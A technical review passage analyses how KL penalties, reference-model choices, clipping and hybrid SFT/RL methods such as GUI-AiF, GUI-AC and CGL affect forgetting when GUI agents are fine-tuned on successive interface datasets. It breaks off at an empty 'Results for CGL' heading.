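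The value of k3 estimates KL(new ‖ reference), but its gradient follows KL(reference ‖ new). In the settings example, this gradient pushes the menu entry's score back up about 11 times as strongly as the gradient of KL(new ‖ reference) would. If all three studies used this common implementation, they applied the same penalty in practice, apart from its weight, but their formulas alone don't show whether they did.

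### No direct protection for old screens

The penalty compares the agent with the reference model only on prompts from the current stage. Suppose an old photo app has its menu at the top left and a new one has it at the top right. The reward teaches the agent to click at the top right in the new app, and a penalty of 0.04 does little to prevent this. If the two apps look alike, the agent may start clicking at the top right in the old app too, which would not worsen any term in the objective.

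The penalty can still help indirectly. On new screens, it discourages changes in the agent's behavior that earn no reward, so fewer unnecessary changes carry over to old screens. But it doesn't protect against the side effects of changes the new task requires.

A developer could fix this by keeping some old screenshots and instructions and calculating the KL on those too. This would need no correct answers or rewards, because the reference model supplies the target. It would still need old data, which *CGL* excludes from its main experiments.

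### Resetting the reference at every stage

A second weakness appears when each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference. Suppose the penalty did cover an old screen, and the probability of the correct answer there fell by 0.1 at each of three stages. Treating all wrong answers as one outcome, the divergences in nats, with the newer model in front, are:

| Stage | Probability of the correct answer | KL from the previous stage | KL from the start |
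|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.7 → 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.311 |

The KL divergences for the three stages add up to 0.095 nats, less than a third of the divergence between the first and last models. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so splitting the same decline into smaller steps reduces the total. If the decline were spread over 30 stages of one percentage point each, the total would be about 0.009 nats. An agent that developers retrain every month could therefore lose a skill gradually without incurring a large penalty at any stage.

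Keeping the original base model as the reference prevents this, but the base model lacks the skills the agent learned in earlier stages, so the KL penalty can't protect those skills and may weaken them. Another option is to use specialist teachers for different domains as references.

The GUI studies don't make clear which reference model they used. Liu and colleagues describe it as "typically the model from before the optimization step", which could mean before the current stage or before a single update. The second reading is unlikely because the model barely changes in one update, so removing the penalty would have had little effect. Neither *CGL* nor the objective in Lin and colleagues' paper identifies the reference model.

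Training software often uses a copy of a run's starting checkpoint as the reference. If the researchers ran each stage as a separate job with default settings, they reset the reference each time. In *CGL*, the original base model would have been a poor reference because it got every step right in fewer than 2% of recordings.

### Removing the penalty in *CGL*

*CGL* tests SFT and GRPO with and without the penalty on its stream of app categories. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B in the first training order, the forgetting measures were:

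| | Without KL | With KL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −5.73 | −1.01 |
| GRPO | training collapsed | −0.62 |

Adding the KL penalty to SFT reduced forgetting by 82% and raised the share of recordings with every step right from 23.5% to 34.7%, compared with 36.8% for GRPO. SFT with the penalty still learned new material, scoring 80.7% on the last category, compared with 80.4% for plain SFT.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't the only reason GRPO forgets so little. GRPO forgot less than SFT with the penalty in all three training orders, and with the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model (−0.93 versus −1.78). But this advantage is small compared with how much the penalty improved SFT. On these figures, a developer who can't run RFT could get most of the benefit by adding the penalty to SFT.

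That improvement is surprisingly large for such a weak penalty. *CGL* says its constraint is the same as GRPO's, which implies a weight of 0.01. If the penalty is KL(reference ‖ policy), it can pull a token's logit by at most 0.01, while SFT pushes up the correct token's logit by one minus the token's current probability. The two balance only when that probability is about 0.99. If the penalty is KL(policy ‖ reference), it is even weaker at that probability.

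Perhaps much of SFT's damage comes from further raising the probability of answers to which the model already assigns 99%. Another possibility is a difference in learning rate. *CGL* doesn't give the rate for SFT with the penalty. If that run used GRPO's lower rate, some of its improvement probably came from smaller steps.

GRPO without the KL penalty collapsed and failed to learn the new task, so the most important cell of the table has no number. The collapse shows that this training setup needed the penalty to work, but it doesn't show how much a successful run without the penalty would have forgotten.

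### Removing the penalty on the device stream

Liu and colleagues removed the penalty from their own method, GUI-AiF, which adds bonuses to GRPO for spreading out the predicted boxes. Average accuracy after each stage was:

| After | V1 with KL | V1 without KL | V2 with KL | V2 without KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 78.1% | 71.6% | 80.9% | 73.9% |
| Desktop | 80.3% | 73.2% | 81.9% | 75.8% |
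| Web | 81.7% | 77.1% | 83.5% | 79.6% |

Final accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro also fell, from 19.0% to 18.4%. Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that the penalty prevents training from overwriting earlier knowledge.

However, most of the difference appears immediately. On V1, the gap is already 6.5 points after the mobile stage, before the model trains on a second type of device, and it narrows to 4.6 by the end. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it narrows from 3.9 points to 0.6. If the penalty mainly prevented later stages from erasing earlier ones, the gap should widen as the stream continues.

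The run without the penalty even looks better on backward transfer, because it started poorly. On V1, its accuracy on phone and desktop screens rose by an average of 6.1 points after the model had trained on them, compared with 0.7 points for the run with the penalty. After the mobile stage, the model without the penalty located text targets on phones 83.5% of the time, down from 90.2% in the base model, and later training raised this to 93.0%. These results suggest that the penalty improved training more than retention.

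The results on web icons do suggest that the penalty helps retain what the base model knew. On V1, accuracy on these targets started at 64.1%. Without the penalty, it fell to 48.5% after the desktop stage and finished at 56.3%. With the penalty, it rose to 68.2%. On V2, accuracy started at 64.5% and finished at 61.1% without the penalty and 70.5% with it. Web icons are only one of six groups of targets, but the differences are large.

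GUI-AiF may also depend on the penalty more than ordinary GRPO does. Its bonuses reward the model for making varied guesses, whether or not they are correct, and the penalty is the main restraint on this. Without the penalty, GUI-AiF finished V1 at 77.1%, the same as GUI-G2, which doesn't have the bonuses. How much ordinary GRPO would lose on this stream without its penalty is unknown.

### Seven tasks without the penalty

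The most detailed evidence that RFT can retain skills without the penalty comes from *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025). Lai, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven datasets of questions about images, one after another. The questions covered school science, text in photographs, pictures taken by blind people, everyday scenes, geometry, medical pathology and computer-generated objects.

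They compared SFT with GRPO and two other RFT algorithms, RLOO and ReMax. RLOO judges each rollout against the average reward of the others, while ReMax judges it against the answer the model produces when it always picks the most likely token. All three used a KL weight of 0.01. In percent, the results at the end of the stream were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting measure | Science | Pathology |
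|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.5 | – | 90.5 | 21.8 |
| SFT | 54.0 | −10.4 | 76.1 | 62.2 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | −2.3 | 93.0 | 41.3 |
| RLOO | 59.6 | −2.1 | 94.0 | 40.5 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | −3.8 | 87.6 | 33.3 |
| SFT on all tasks at once | 62.9 | – | 95.2 | 61.6 |

This forgetting measure compares each final score with the best score the model reached on that task. It also includes the last task, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those in *CGL*.

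GRPO finished with a higher average than SFT and forgot much less, but it learned less about pathology. SFT can teach medical terms that the base model would rarely produce, but RFT can learn from a correct answer only if one appears among the rollouts. A low forgetting score can also mislead, since ReMax forgot much less than SFT but had almost the same final accuracy.

As in *CGL*, the comparison is also weakened by unequal learning rates, $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RFT. Each result comes from a single run because, according to Lai and colleagues, each stream takes about 150 GPU-hours.

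They then removed GRPO's penalty and tested the model on the seven tasks and three general benchmarks. MMMU asks college-level questions about images, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in text, and POPE checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. The scores were:

| Test | Base model | GRPO | GRPO without KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven tasks | 49.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
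| MMMU, with reasoning | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE, with reasoning | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct answers | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't the main reason models trained with RFT retain performance on earlier tasks. The first row supports this, as do the results of Chen and colleagues, who saw little change in most of their runs without the penalty.

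But training without the penalty was so unstable during the last three tasks that Lai and colleagues had to restart it several times from the previous task's checkpoint. The score of 59.5 therefore comes from runs that eventually worked, and a developer who trained only once could have done much worse.

The model also did worse on POPE when it reasoned before answering, scoring 12.4 points below the base model. When it answered directly, it scored above the base model, so it could evidently still recognise the objects, and the damage was probably in its written reasoning. The problem did not show up on any of the seven training tasks. An agent that reasons before each click could have a similar problem even if it scores well on grounding when tested without reasoning.

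### Does reward variance protect old skills?

If the penalty isn't responsible, some other feature of RFT must be. Lai and colleagues first proposed that RFT automatically makes smaller changes to the parameters that earlier tasks depend on. They define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(g)=g^{\top}F\,g$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers to old tasks respond to a change in each parameter. An update has a high risk if it moves the parameters in directions to which those answers are sensitive.

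For one prompt, the SFT gradient is $-\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a^{*})$, with $a^{*}$ the supplied answer. The RFT gradient for a sampled answer is $A(a)\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a)$. If the advantage $A$ is the reward minus its mean, the average of $A^2$ is the variance of the reward. Lai and colleagues assume that the size of the advantage is unrelated to the gradient's effect on old tasks, and that sampled answers affect those tasks about as much as the supplied answer does. This gives

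$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\mathrm{RFT}})\big]\approx\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathcal{R}(g_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance peaks at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to about 0.05 when it succeeds 95% of the time. RFT would therefore always carry less risk than SFT, and the least on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lai and colleagues say that high variance makes updates gentler, which contradicts their own equation.

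The result also doesn't apply to GRPO as they used it. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the average squared advantage is 1 in any group with mixed rewards, and the variance factor disappears. RLOO doesn't make this division, yet it led to about as much forgetting as GRPO.

The second assumption is also doubtful. A supplied answer to which the model assigns low probability usually produces a larger gradient than a typical answer the model generates itself. The proof assumes this difference doesn't exist, yet it is a leading explanation for why on-policy training causes less forgetting.

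Even a factor of 0.25 is modest compared with the effect of the learning rate. Risk grows with the square of the step size, so SFT could achieve the same reduction by halving its step size. With plain gradient descent, the tenfold difference in learning rate between the SFT and RFT runs would change the risk by a factor of 100. The optimisers used in practice complicate this calculation, but the gap in learning rates is still a simpler explanation for at least part of the result.

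*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* offered a different explanation when it appeared at ICML in 2026. With RFT, the model learns nothing from prompts on which every rollout fails, while SFT trains it toward the supplied answer regardless. This describes GRPO better, but such selection can't be sufficient, because Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT also trained only on problems the starting model could solve, and the model still forgot severely.

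### Filtering out prompts the model can't solve

Lai and colleagues turned the idea of selective learning into a method called RIF-RFT, short for rollout-based instance filtering. Before each stage, the current model tries every training example a few times. The method discards examples on which no attempt earns a reward, then runs ordinary RFT on the rest.

The filter kept 48.4% of the data and cut total compute by about 44%, from 153.8 to 86.6 GPU-hours. Filtering took 1.4 GPU-hours. In a test on the last two tasks, training on the filtered data gave an average accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 42.6% for a random selection of the same size, so the choice of examples seems to matter.

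However, it didn't reduce forgetting on the full stream. The forgetting measure worsened from −2.3 with GRPO to −4.5, and average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.5%. The KL penalty may partly explain this. Prompts on which every rollout fails affect the model only through the penalty, so discarding them removes examples that held the model near its reference. Discarding them also prevents the model from retrying problems it might have learned to solve later in the stage.

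*CGL* tested the same filter on phone apps. With the filter, the forgetting measure was −0.58, almost the same as GRPO's −0.62, but the agent got every step right in only 32.9% of recordings, compared with 36.8% for GRPO. The filter has a serious drawback for an agent facing a redesign, because if a button has moved and every rollout clicks the old position, it discards the screen the agent most needs to learn.

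### Stability and retention

*CGL* and Lai and colleagues seem to disagree about the KL penalty, though they used nearly identical GRPO settings, including a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a KL weight of 0.01, eight rollouts per prompt and a rollout batch of 512. Both had trouble training without the penalty. *CGL* reports a collapse, while Lai and colleagues restarted their runs until they succeeded and then found almost the same accuracy on the seven tasks as with the penalty. The penalty can be necessary for reliable training without being the main reason a successful run preserves accuracy on earlier tasks.

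The large effect on SFT fits this account. A penalty can only prevent drift that would otherwise occur, and SFT on answers the model didn't write tends to cause more drift than RFT. With GRPO, training on the model's own answers has already removed much of the drift, so the penalty has less to prevent. GUI-AiF falls between the two because it trains the model on its own answers but also rewards them for spreading out.

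The penalty may matter more for abilities outside the training stream. Without it, Lai and colleagues' model described pictures less accurately when it reasoned, and GUI-AiF lost accuracy on web icons before it had trained on any web data. A test limited to the tasks the agent has just learned would not detect either loss. The penalty does not guarantee retention, since *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* reports severe forgetting under standard RL on a more varied set of tasks.

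The penalty is a low-overhead precaution for developers, requiring a second copy of the model in memory and one extra pass over each rollout. The choice of reference may matter as much as the penalty's weight, but neither *CGL* nor Liu and colleagues compared a fixed reference with one reset at each stage. A useful test would run ordinary GRPO both ways over many small interface updates, with several random seeds, and measure performance on the original screens after each update.

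## How reinforcement updates go wrong when the screen changes, and three repairs

RFT can only strengthen answers that the model samples, and after a redesign the model may rarely sample the right one. Three methods from the first half of 2026 are meant to fix this for computer-use agents. GUI-AiF rewards varied answers, GUI-AC changes how strongly each answer counts, and CGL falls back on SFT when every answer fails.

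### Four rollouts on an unfamiliar screen

Suppose a software update moves the settings icon from the top right of the screen to the top left. The agent still clicks the top right 95% of the time and clicks the new position the other 5%. A click inside the icon earns a reward of 1, and any other click earns 0. GRPO samples four rollouts.

In 81% of such groups, all four clicks miss, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about the icon's new position. Only the KL penalty still affects the update, and it pulls the agent toward the reference model, which tends to click the old position.

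The share of groups with no correct click falls slowly as groups get larger. With eight rollouts, the number *CGL* uses, it is still 66%. If the agent gave the new position a probability of 0.1%, the share would be more than 99% at either group size.

About 17% of groups of four contain exactly one correct click. That click gets an advantage of +1.73, and each miss gets −0.58. With two correct clicks, each would get only +1, and with three, each would get +0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces a correct click most strongly when the rest of the group misses, which is useful on a new screen as long as the group contains a correct click.

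Graded rewards such as GUI-G2's avoid most zero-advantage groups but can give too much weight to small differences. Suppose all four clicks miss and earn 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 for closeness. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The nearest miss gets 82% of the advantage that a single correct click among the four would get. This helps if moving nearer eventually leads to the icon, but on a crowded toolbar the nearest miss may be a click on the wrong button.

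### Clipping a rare correct answer

When the agent does find the new position, GRPO's upper clip can slow its learning if the correct tokens were unlikely. Suppose the outcome depends on one token, the first digit of the x coordinate, and the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.05 when it sampled the answer. With a clipping margin of 0.2, raising that probability above 0.06 doesn't improve the objective any further. The clip wouldn't affect a correct digit that started at 0.9, because even a rise to 1 would multiply its probability by only 1.11.

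If every batch that contained the right answer raised that answer's probability by the full 20%, it would take 13 such batches for the probability to pass 0.5, or five with a margin of 0.65. The real delay would be longer, because at the start fewer than one group in five contains the right answer.

The clip is much less restrictive for common wrong answers. The probability of a wrong digit can fall from 0.95 to 0.76 before further reductions stop improving the objective. Some of the lost probability may go to the right digit, so the right digit's probability can rise even after its own clip takes effect.

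Clipping matters only if the training code makes several updates between rounds of sampling, because the ratio starts at 1 after each round. *CGL* uses a rollout batch of 512 and a training batch of 16, which suggests many updates per round, so clipping could matter there.

### GUI-AiF: rewarding varied guesses

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary rewards fit an agent too closely to the positions and sizes of elements on its current screens. Their method, GUI-AiF, adds two bonuses for variety. The first is the variance of the predicted click positions. For $N$ boxes with centres $c_i$ and an average centre $\bar c$, it is

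$$R_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|c_i-\bar c\|^2$$

The second bonus treats each box as a two-dimensional bell curve. The curve's mean $\mu_i$ is the centre of the box, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ has variances proportional to the box's width and height. The bonus is the average separation over all pairs of boxes:

$$R_r=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}D_B(i,j)$$

$$D_B(i,j)=\frac18(\mu_i-\mu_j)^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)+\frac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_i\,\det\Sigma_j}}$$

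$D_B$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger when two distributions overlap less, and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average of the two covariance matrices. The first term grows as the centres move apart relative to the size of the boxes, and the second grows as the boxes differ more in size or shape.

Although Liu and colleagues designed this bonus to encourage varied sizes, it also rewards varied positions. Two equal boxes with centres one standard deviation apart have a distance of 0.125, while two boxes with the same centre, one twice as wide and tall as the other, have a distance of only 0.06.

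GUI-AiF adds a total bonus of $15R_p+0.5R_r$ to the advantage of every rollout in the group. If it added the bonus to the rewards instead, GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group mean, because every rollout in the group gets the same bonus.

Neither bonus depends on the true box. If four scattered clicks all miss under an all-or-nothing reward, their original advantages are all zero and the bonus makes them all positive, so the update raises the probability of four wrong clicks. Over many groups, much of this effect cancels out, because the bonus raises click probabilities less in groups with less spread. The remaining effect tends to make guesses more varied, whether or not they are right.

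The bonus can also be large. Pixel coordinates would give very large variances, so this example assumes coordinates that run from 0 to 1 across the screen. Four clicks near the corners, at 0.1 and 0.9 in each direction, have a variance of 0.32 and get a position bonus of 4.8, almost three times the advantage of a lone correct click. Four clicks within a few hundredths of one another get a bonus of less than 0.1.

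Bonuses for varied guesses could help an agent find a moved icon, but they don't disappear once the agent knows where to click. Liu and colleagues conclude that these bonuses appear to conflict with the rewards for accuracy. Over the first 200 steps of their mobile and normal-resolution training stages, the bonuses tended to be high when the accuracy rewards were low, and vice versa.

### Gains and ablations for GUI-AiF

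Even so, GUI-AiF improves on GUI-G2, the recipe it adds its bonuses to. Final accuracy rises from 77.1% to 81.7% on ScreenSpot V1, from 80.3% to 83.5% on V2, and from 16.7% to 19.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Adding the bonuses to SE-GUI† instead raises final accuracy by 2.8 points on V1 and 2.3 on V2, so the gain doesn't depend on GUI-G2's reward.

On V1, GUI-AiF leads GUI-G2 by 5.9 points after the mobile stage and by 4.6 points at the end. The bonuses therefore seem to improve what the agent learns in the first stage, or limit the damage that stage does, more than they protect skills during later stages.

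A run that trained GUI-AiF on all three datasets at once supports this. It reached 81.1% on V1 and 83.8% on V2, almost the same as training in stages, so learning the datasets one after another lowers this method's scores very little on these tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the similar scores partly to labelling errors in the benchmarks, which could hide a real advantage of joint training.

Removing either bonus gives a stranger result:

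| Bonuses | V1, after mobile | V1, after desktop | V1, final | V2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (GUI-G2) | 72.2% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 80.3% |
| Position only | 76.9% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 80.3% |
| Region only | 75.5% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 77.8% |
| Both | 78.1% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 83.5% |

Each bonus alone helps after the mobile stage, but by the end neither does better than GUI-G2. Together they add 4.6 points on V1, which is hard to explain because both reward the agent for moving its boxes apart.

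Much of the difference appears on web icons during the desktop stage. Accuracy on those icons on V1 falls from 63.1% to 51.5% with the position bonus alone and from 61.7% to 49.0% with the region bonus alone, but rises from 65.1% to 66.2% with both. An interaction between the bonuses could cause this, but so could the larger total bonus or an unlucky run. Repeating the ablation with several seeds, and with each single bonus scaled up, would help distinguish these explanations.

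Liu and colleagues conclude that adapting to new positions matters more than adapting to new sizes. The scores somewhat support this, especially on V2, but the evidence is weaker because both bonuses, not just the one for position, reward changes in position.

### GUI-AC: changing how much each rollout counts

GUI-AC, which Lin and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps GUI-AiF's variety bonuses and adds two changes to the update rule. It sorts rollouts by their advantage and by the probability the model assigned to them:

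| | High probability | Low probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | a good answer the model already favours | Exploration: a good answer the model rarely gives |
| Negative advantage | Overconfidence: a bad answer the model favours | a bad answer the model rarely gives |

On the screen with the moved icon, the lone click on the new position counts as exploration, and the three clicks on the old position count as overconfidence. GUI-AC concentrates on these two regions. Probability alone can't separate them from the other regions, because a confident answer may come from a well-learned skill or an outdated habit.

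Both changes use grounding certainty, $c$, the share of a group's rollouts that score above 0.6. With four rollouts, $c$ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The name is slightly misleading because $c$ measures how often the group succeeds rather than how sure the model is. For example, four confident clicks on the old position give a certainty of zero.

Dynamic clipping raises the upper clipping margin for exploratory rollouts when certainty is low:

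$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}=\varepsilon\,\big(1+k(1-c)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $k=3$, the margin stays at 0.2 when every rollout succeeds. When one of four succeeds, $c=0.25$ and the margin becomes 0.65. A correct digit that starts at probability 0.05 can then rise to 0.0825, instead of 0.06, before the clip takes effect.

Adaptive advantage penalizes overconfident failures more strongly. It also uses certainty to reduce the influence of unreliable groups, and the parameter $a_{\min}=0.2$ limits this reduction. Lin and colleagues found that a smaller value made updates too cautious, while a larger one gave uncertain samples too much influence.

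### Better learning or better retention?

GUI-AC scores higher than GUI-AiF on all three benchmarks. The forward transfer figures below follow from the published scores, with text and icons weighted equally:

| | GUI-G2 | GUI-AiF | GUI-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, after mobile | 72.2% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| V1, final | 77.1% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| V2, final | 80.3% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, final | 16.7% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
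| Forward transfer, V1 | −2.8 | +4.5 | +8.2 |

GUI-AC leads by 2.3 points on V1, 1.6 on V2 and 4.1 on ScreenSpot-Pro. Lin and colleagues found that scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.6 points between random seeds, so chance probably doesn't explain these leads.

Whether GUI-AC forgets less is less clear. Backward transfer on V1 is +1.57 points for GUI-AC and +0.70 for GUI-AiF, but it is +2.3 for GUI-G2, which performs worst. On V2, the difference almost disappears, with published scores giving about +1.5 for GUI-AC and +1.4 for GUI-AiF. GUI-AC leads GUI-AiF by 2.6 points on V1 after the first stage and by 2.3 at the end, so its higher final score comes mostly from better learning at the start. Forward transfer shows this benefit more directly, because GUI-AC does much better on desktop and web screens before it trains on them.

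On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-AC's entire lead over GUI-AiF comes from text targets. Averaged over the six groups of software, GUI-AC's accuracy on text is 36.8%, compared with 27.8% for GUI-AiF, but its accuracy on icons is slightly lower, at 9.6% compared with about 10.2%. Small icons in professional software remain difficult for both methods.

As with GUI-AiF, each component helps much less alone than the two do together:

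| Version | V1, final | V2, final |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-AiF | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Adaptive advantage only | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Dynamic clipping only | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Both (GUI-AC) | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Lin and colleagues say the improvement comes mainly from dynamic clipping. Its lead over adaptive advantage is 0.8 points on V1 but only 0.1 on V2, well within the variation between seeds. On V2, GUI-AiF also does worse with either component alone than with neither. The results favour combining the two, but don't show which matters more.

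They also tried simpler changes to GUI-AiF. Sampling eight rollouts instead of four gave 81.2% on V1, halving the learning rate gave 80.4%, and setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.4 gave 79.7%. All three also lowered the final score on V2. Smaller steps are not always better for a stream. GUI-AiF already used a low learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and halving it reduced average accuracy on both V1 and V2 from the desktop stage onward.

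The third change would suggest that a wider clip helps only when it is selective, if the change was to GRPO's clip. It may not have been, because Lin and colleagues describe it as "stronger gradient clipping", and a larger margin in GRPO's clip would make clipping weaker. If they changed a different clip, such as a limit on the size of the gradient, the run doesn't test this explanation.

GUI-AC's scores depend on its settings, though most of the settings tested still beat GUI-AiF. Changing the certainty threshold from 0.6 lowered the final V1 score to 83.5% at 0.4 and 82.6% at 0.8. The chosen values performed best on the same benchmarks used for the headline scores, so those scores may be somewhat optimistic for a new stream.

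Training also became steadier. Under GUI-AiF, rewards fluctuated sharply after each change of device, and more groups had low certainty. Both effects were milder under GUI-AC. This fits GUI-AC's purpose, but rewards on the current data can't show whether the agent still remembers earlier screens.

GUI-AC is limited after major redesigns because certainty can stay near zero for a long time if the agent fails almost completely on the new interface. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that both changes then become nearly constant adjustments. An all-or-nothing reward makes this worse, because a wider clipping margin can't help when no rollout contains the right answer.

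### Losing phone accuracy while training on phones

Both research groups also reversed the device stream, training on web data first, then desktop, then mobile. Liu and colleagues report that GUI-AiF's average accuracy again rises throughout, from 77.5% to 78.1% to 79.2% on V1. Its accuracy on phone screens tells a different story:

| Phone targets, V1 | After web | After desktop | After mobile |
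|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 94.9% | 95.6% | 89.7% |
| Icons | 74.7% | 69.4% | 72.6% |

Training on mobile data using RFT with a KL penalty reduced accuracy on phone text by 5.9 points, a substantial loss on the same type of device as the training data. On V2, accuracy fell similarly, from 95.9% to 89.7%. Lin and colleagues found a smaller decline with GUI-AC, from 96.4% to 92.9%, so the problem isn't confined to one method or run.

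Accuracy on icons partly recovered during the mobile stage, but not enough to offset the loss on text. With text and icons weighted equally, GUI-AiF's phone accuracy on V1 fell from 82.5% to about 81.2%. The base model scored about 81.6%, so after three stages, including one on mobile data, the agent was slightly worse on phones than when it started.

The standard measures don't show this loss. Phones are the last task in the reversed stream, so backward transfer excludes them, and forward transfer includes only phone accuracy from before the mobile stage. Accuracy on the other two types of screen improved after the model had trained on them, and backward transfer for the run is about +3.3 points. A developer who looked at average accuracy and both transfer scores would see only improvements.

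The mobile data may suit ScreenSpot's phone text poorly. In the usual order, GUI-AiF scores 92.9% on phone text after the mobile stage and 96.1% after the desktop and web stages. For GUI-AC, the figures are 94.1% and 96.5%. So desktop and web data raise phone-text scores in both methods, and mobile data lowers them when it comes last. SeeClick's phone score also fell during its mobile stage, but by much more.

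A mismatch of this kind would make the agent click the wrong place more often, even though it might still know how to read a phone screen. Neither the KL penalty nor the variety bonuses prevented these additional errors.

### CGL: supplying the answer when every rollout fails

GUI-AiF and GUI-AC still depend on the agent eventually finding the right action. The method in *CGL* supplies that action when the agent doesn't find it. The agent first samples eight rollouts for a prompt. If none earns the maximum reward, CGL adds an SFT loss on the correct action. If at least one does, training on that prompt uses only GRPO.

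A click can earn two points, one for choosing to click and one for landing inside the right element. If eight rollouts all clicked in the wrong place, each would earn one point, so their advantages would all be zero. CGL counts this as a failure because no rollout earned both points, but an RFT method that counted any positive reward as success would count it as a success.

Under this rule, the agent gets less SFT as it improves. If the agent has a 5% chance of success per rollout, about 66% of its groups go to SFT. At 30%, about 6% do, and at 50%, fewer than 0.5% do. CGL therefore restricts SFT to the prompts where GRPO helps least, whereas the filter in RIF-RFT discards prompts on which no rollout earns a reward.

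The combined loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

and the weight $\lambda$ depends on the model's entropy, $H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always chooses the same one. At the start of each stage, CGL raises $\lambda$ to 1 over five training steps. Later, the weight follows

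$$\lambda(H)=(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\min\big(1,\,\kappa e^{\gamma H}\big)+\lambda_{\min}$$

With the published settings, $\lambda_{\max}=1$, $\lambda_{\min}=0$, $\gamma=20$ and $\kappa=e^{-10}$, the weight becomes $\min(1,e^{20H-10})$, which falls steeply as the entropy $H$ drops below 0.5. If the model splits its probability 80/20 between two actions, the entropy is 0.50 and the weight is 1. A 90/10 split gives a weight of about 0.03, and a 99/1 split gives about 0.0001.

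The reasoning behind this schedule comes from a first-order formula for how an update changes entropy:

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

Here $\Delta z_a$ is the change in the score of action $a$. Entropy falls when an update raises the scores of likely actions and rises when the update raises the scores of unlikely ones. *CGL* argues that SFT raises entropy early in a stage, when the correct action is still unlikely, and that GRPO then lowers it by reinforcing successful actions.

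However, whether entropy rises or falls also depends on whether the model's most likely action is correct. Suppose that action is wrong and has a probability of 0.95, while the correct action has 0.05. A GRPO update based on the exact average advantages would lower the wrong action's score and raise the correct one's, so it would also increase entropy. Once the correct action is the most likely, further SFT lowers entropy. The theory describes what usually happens during a stage, but doesn't establish a fixed difference between SFT and GRPO.

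Low entropy can also mean that the model is confidently wrong. An agent that clicks an icon's old position 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.056 on that screen. If the whole training batch looked like this, the formula would almost switch off SFT when the agent needed it. CGL's warm-up strengthens SFT for five steps, but that may not be enough for an action that has become very unlikely.

### Removing conflicting gradients

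CGL's last component compares the gradients of the two losses. If their dot product is negative, a step that reduces the SFT loss tends to increase the GRPO loss. CGL then removes the conflicting part of the SFT gradient:

$$g_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{*}=g_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\frac{g_{\mathrm{SFT}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{GRPO}}}{\|g_{\mathrm{GRPO}}\|^{2}}\,g_{\mathrm{GRPO}}$$

If the dot product is zero or positive, the SFT gradient stays unchanged.

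Take a model with two parameters, and let $g_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=(1,1)$ and $g_{\mathrm{SFT}}=(-3,1)$. Their dot product is −2, and the squared length of the GRPO gradient is 2. The projected SFT gradient is therefore

$$(-3,1)-\frac{-2}{2}(1,1)=(-2,2)$$

which is at right angles to $(1,1)$. With $\lambda=1$, adding the original gradients gives $(-2,2)$, so a small step makes no progress on the GRPO loss. Adding the projected gradient instead gives $(-1,3)$. A small step now reduces the GRPO loss as much as GRPO would alone, while SFT still changes the model in the other direction.

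*CGL* treats the GRPO gradient as the direction that protects earlier skills, but both the GRPO and SFT gradients come from the current stage's data. The projection can prevent SFT from undoing GRPO's progress on new apps, but it can't detect whether the remaining SFT update harms performance on old ones. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so in the example the projection makes SFT lower the second parameter by twice as much. An old skill that depended on a high value of that parameter would degrade more than under the original SFT gradient. Protecting old screens directly would require gradients from those screens, but *CGL* rules out using old data.

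When a prompt goes to SFT, its GRPO gradient often comes only from the KL penalty, so the gradient that CGL protects must then come mainly from other prompts in the batch.

### Results for CGL

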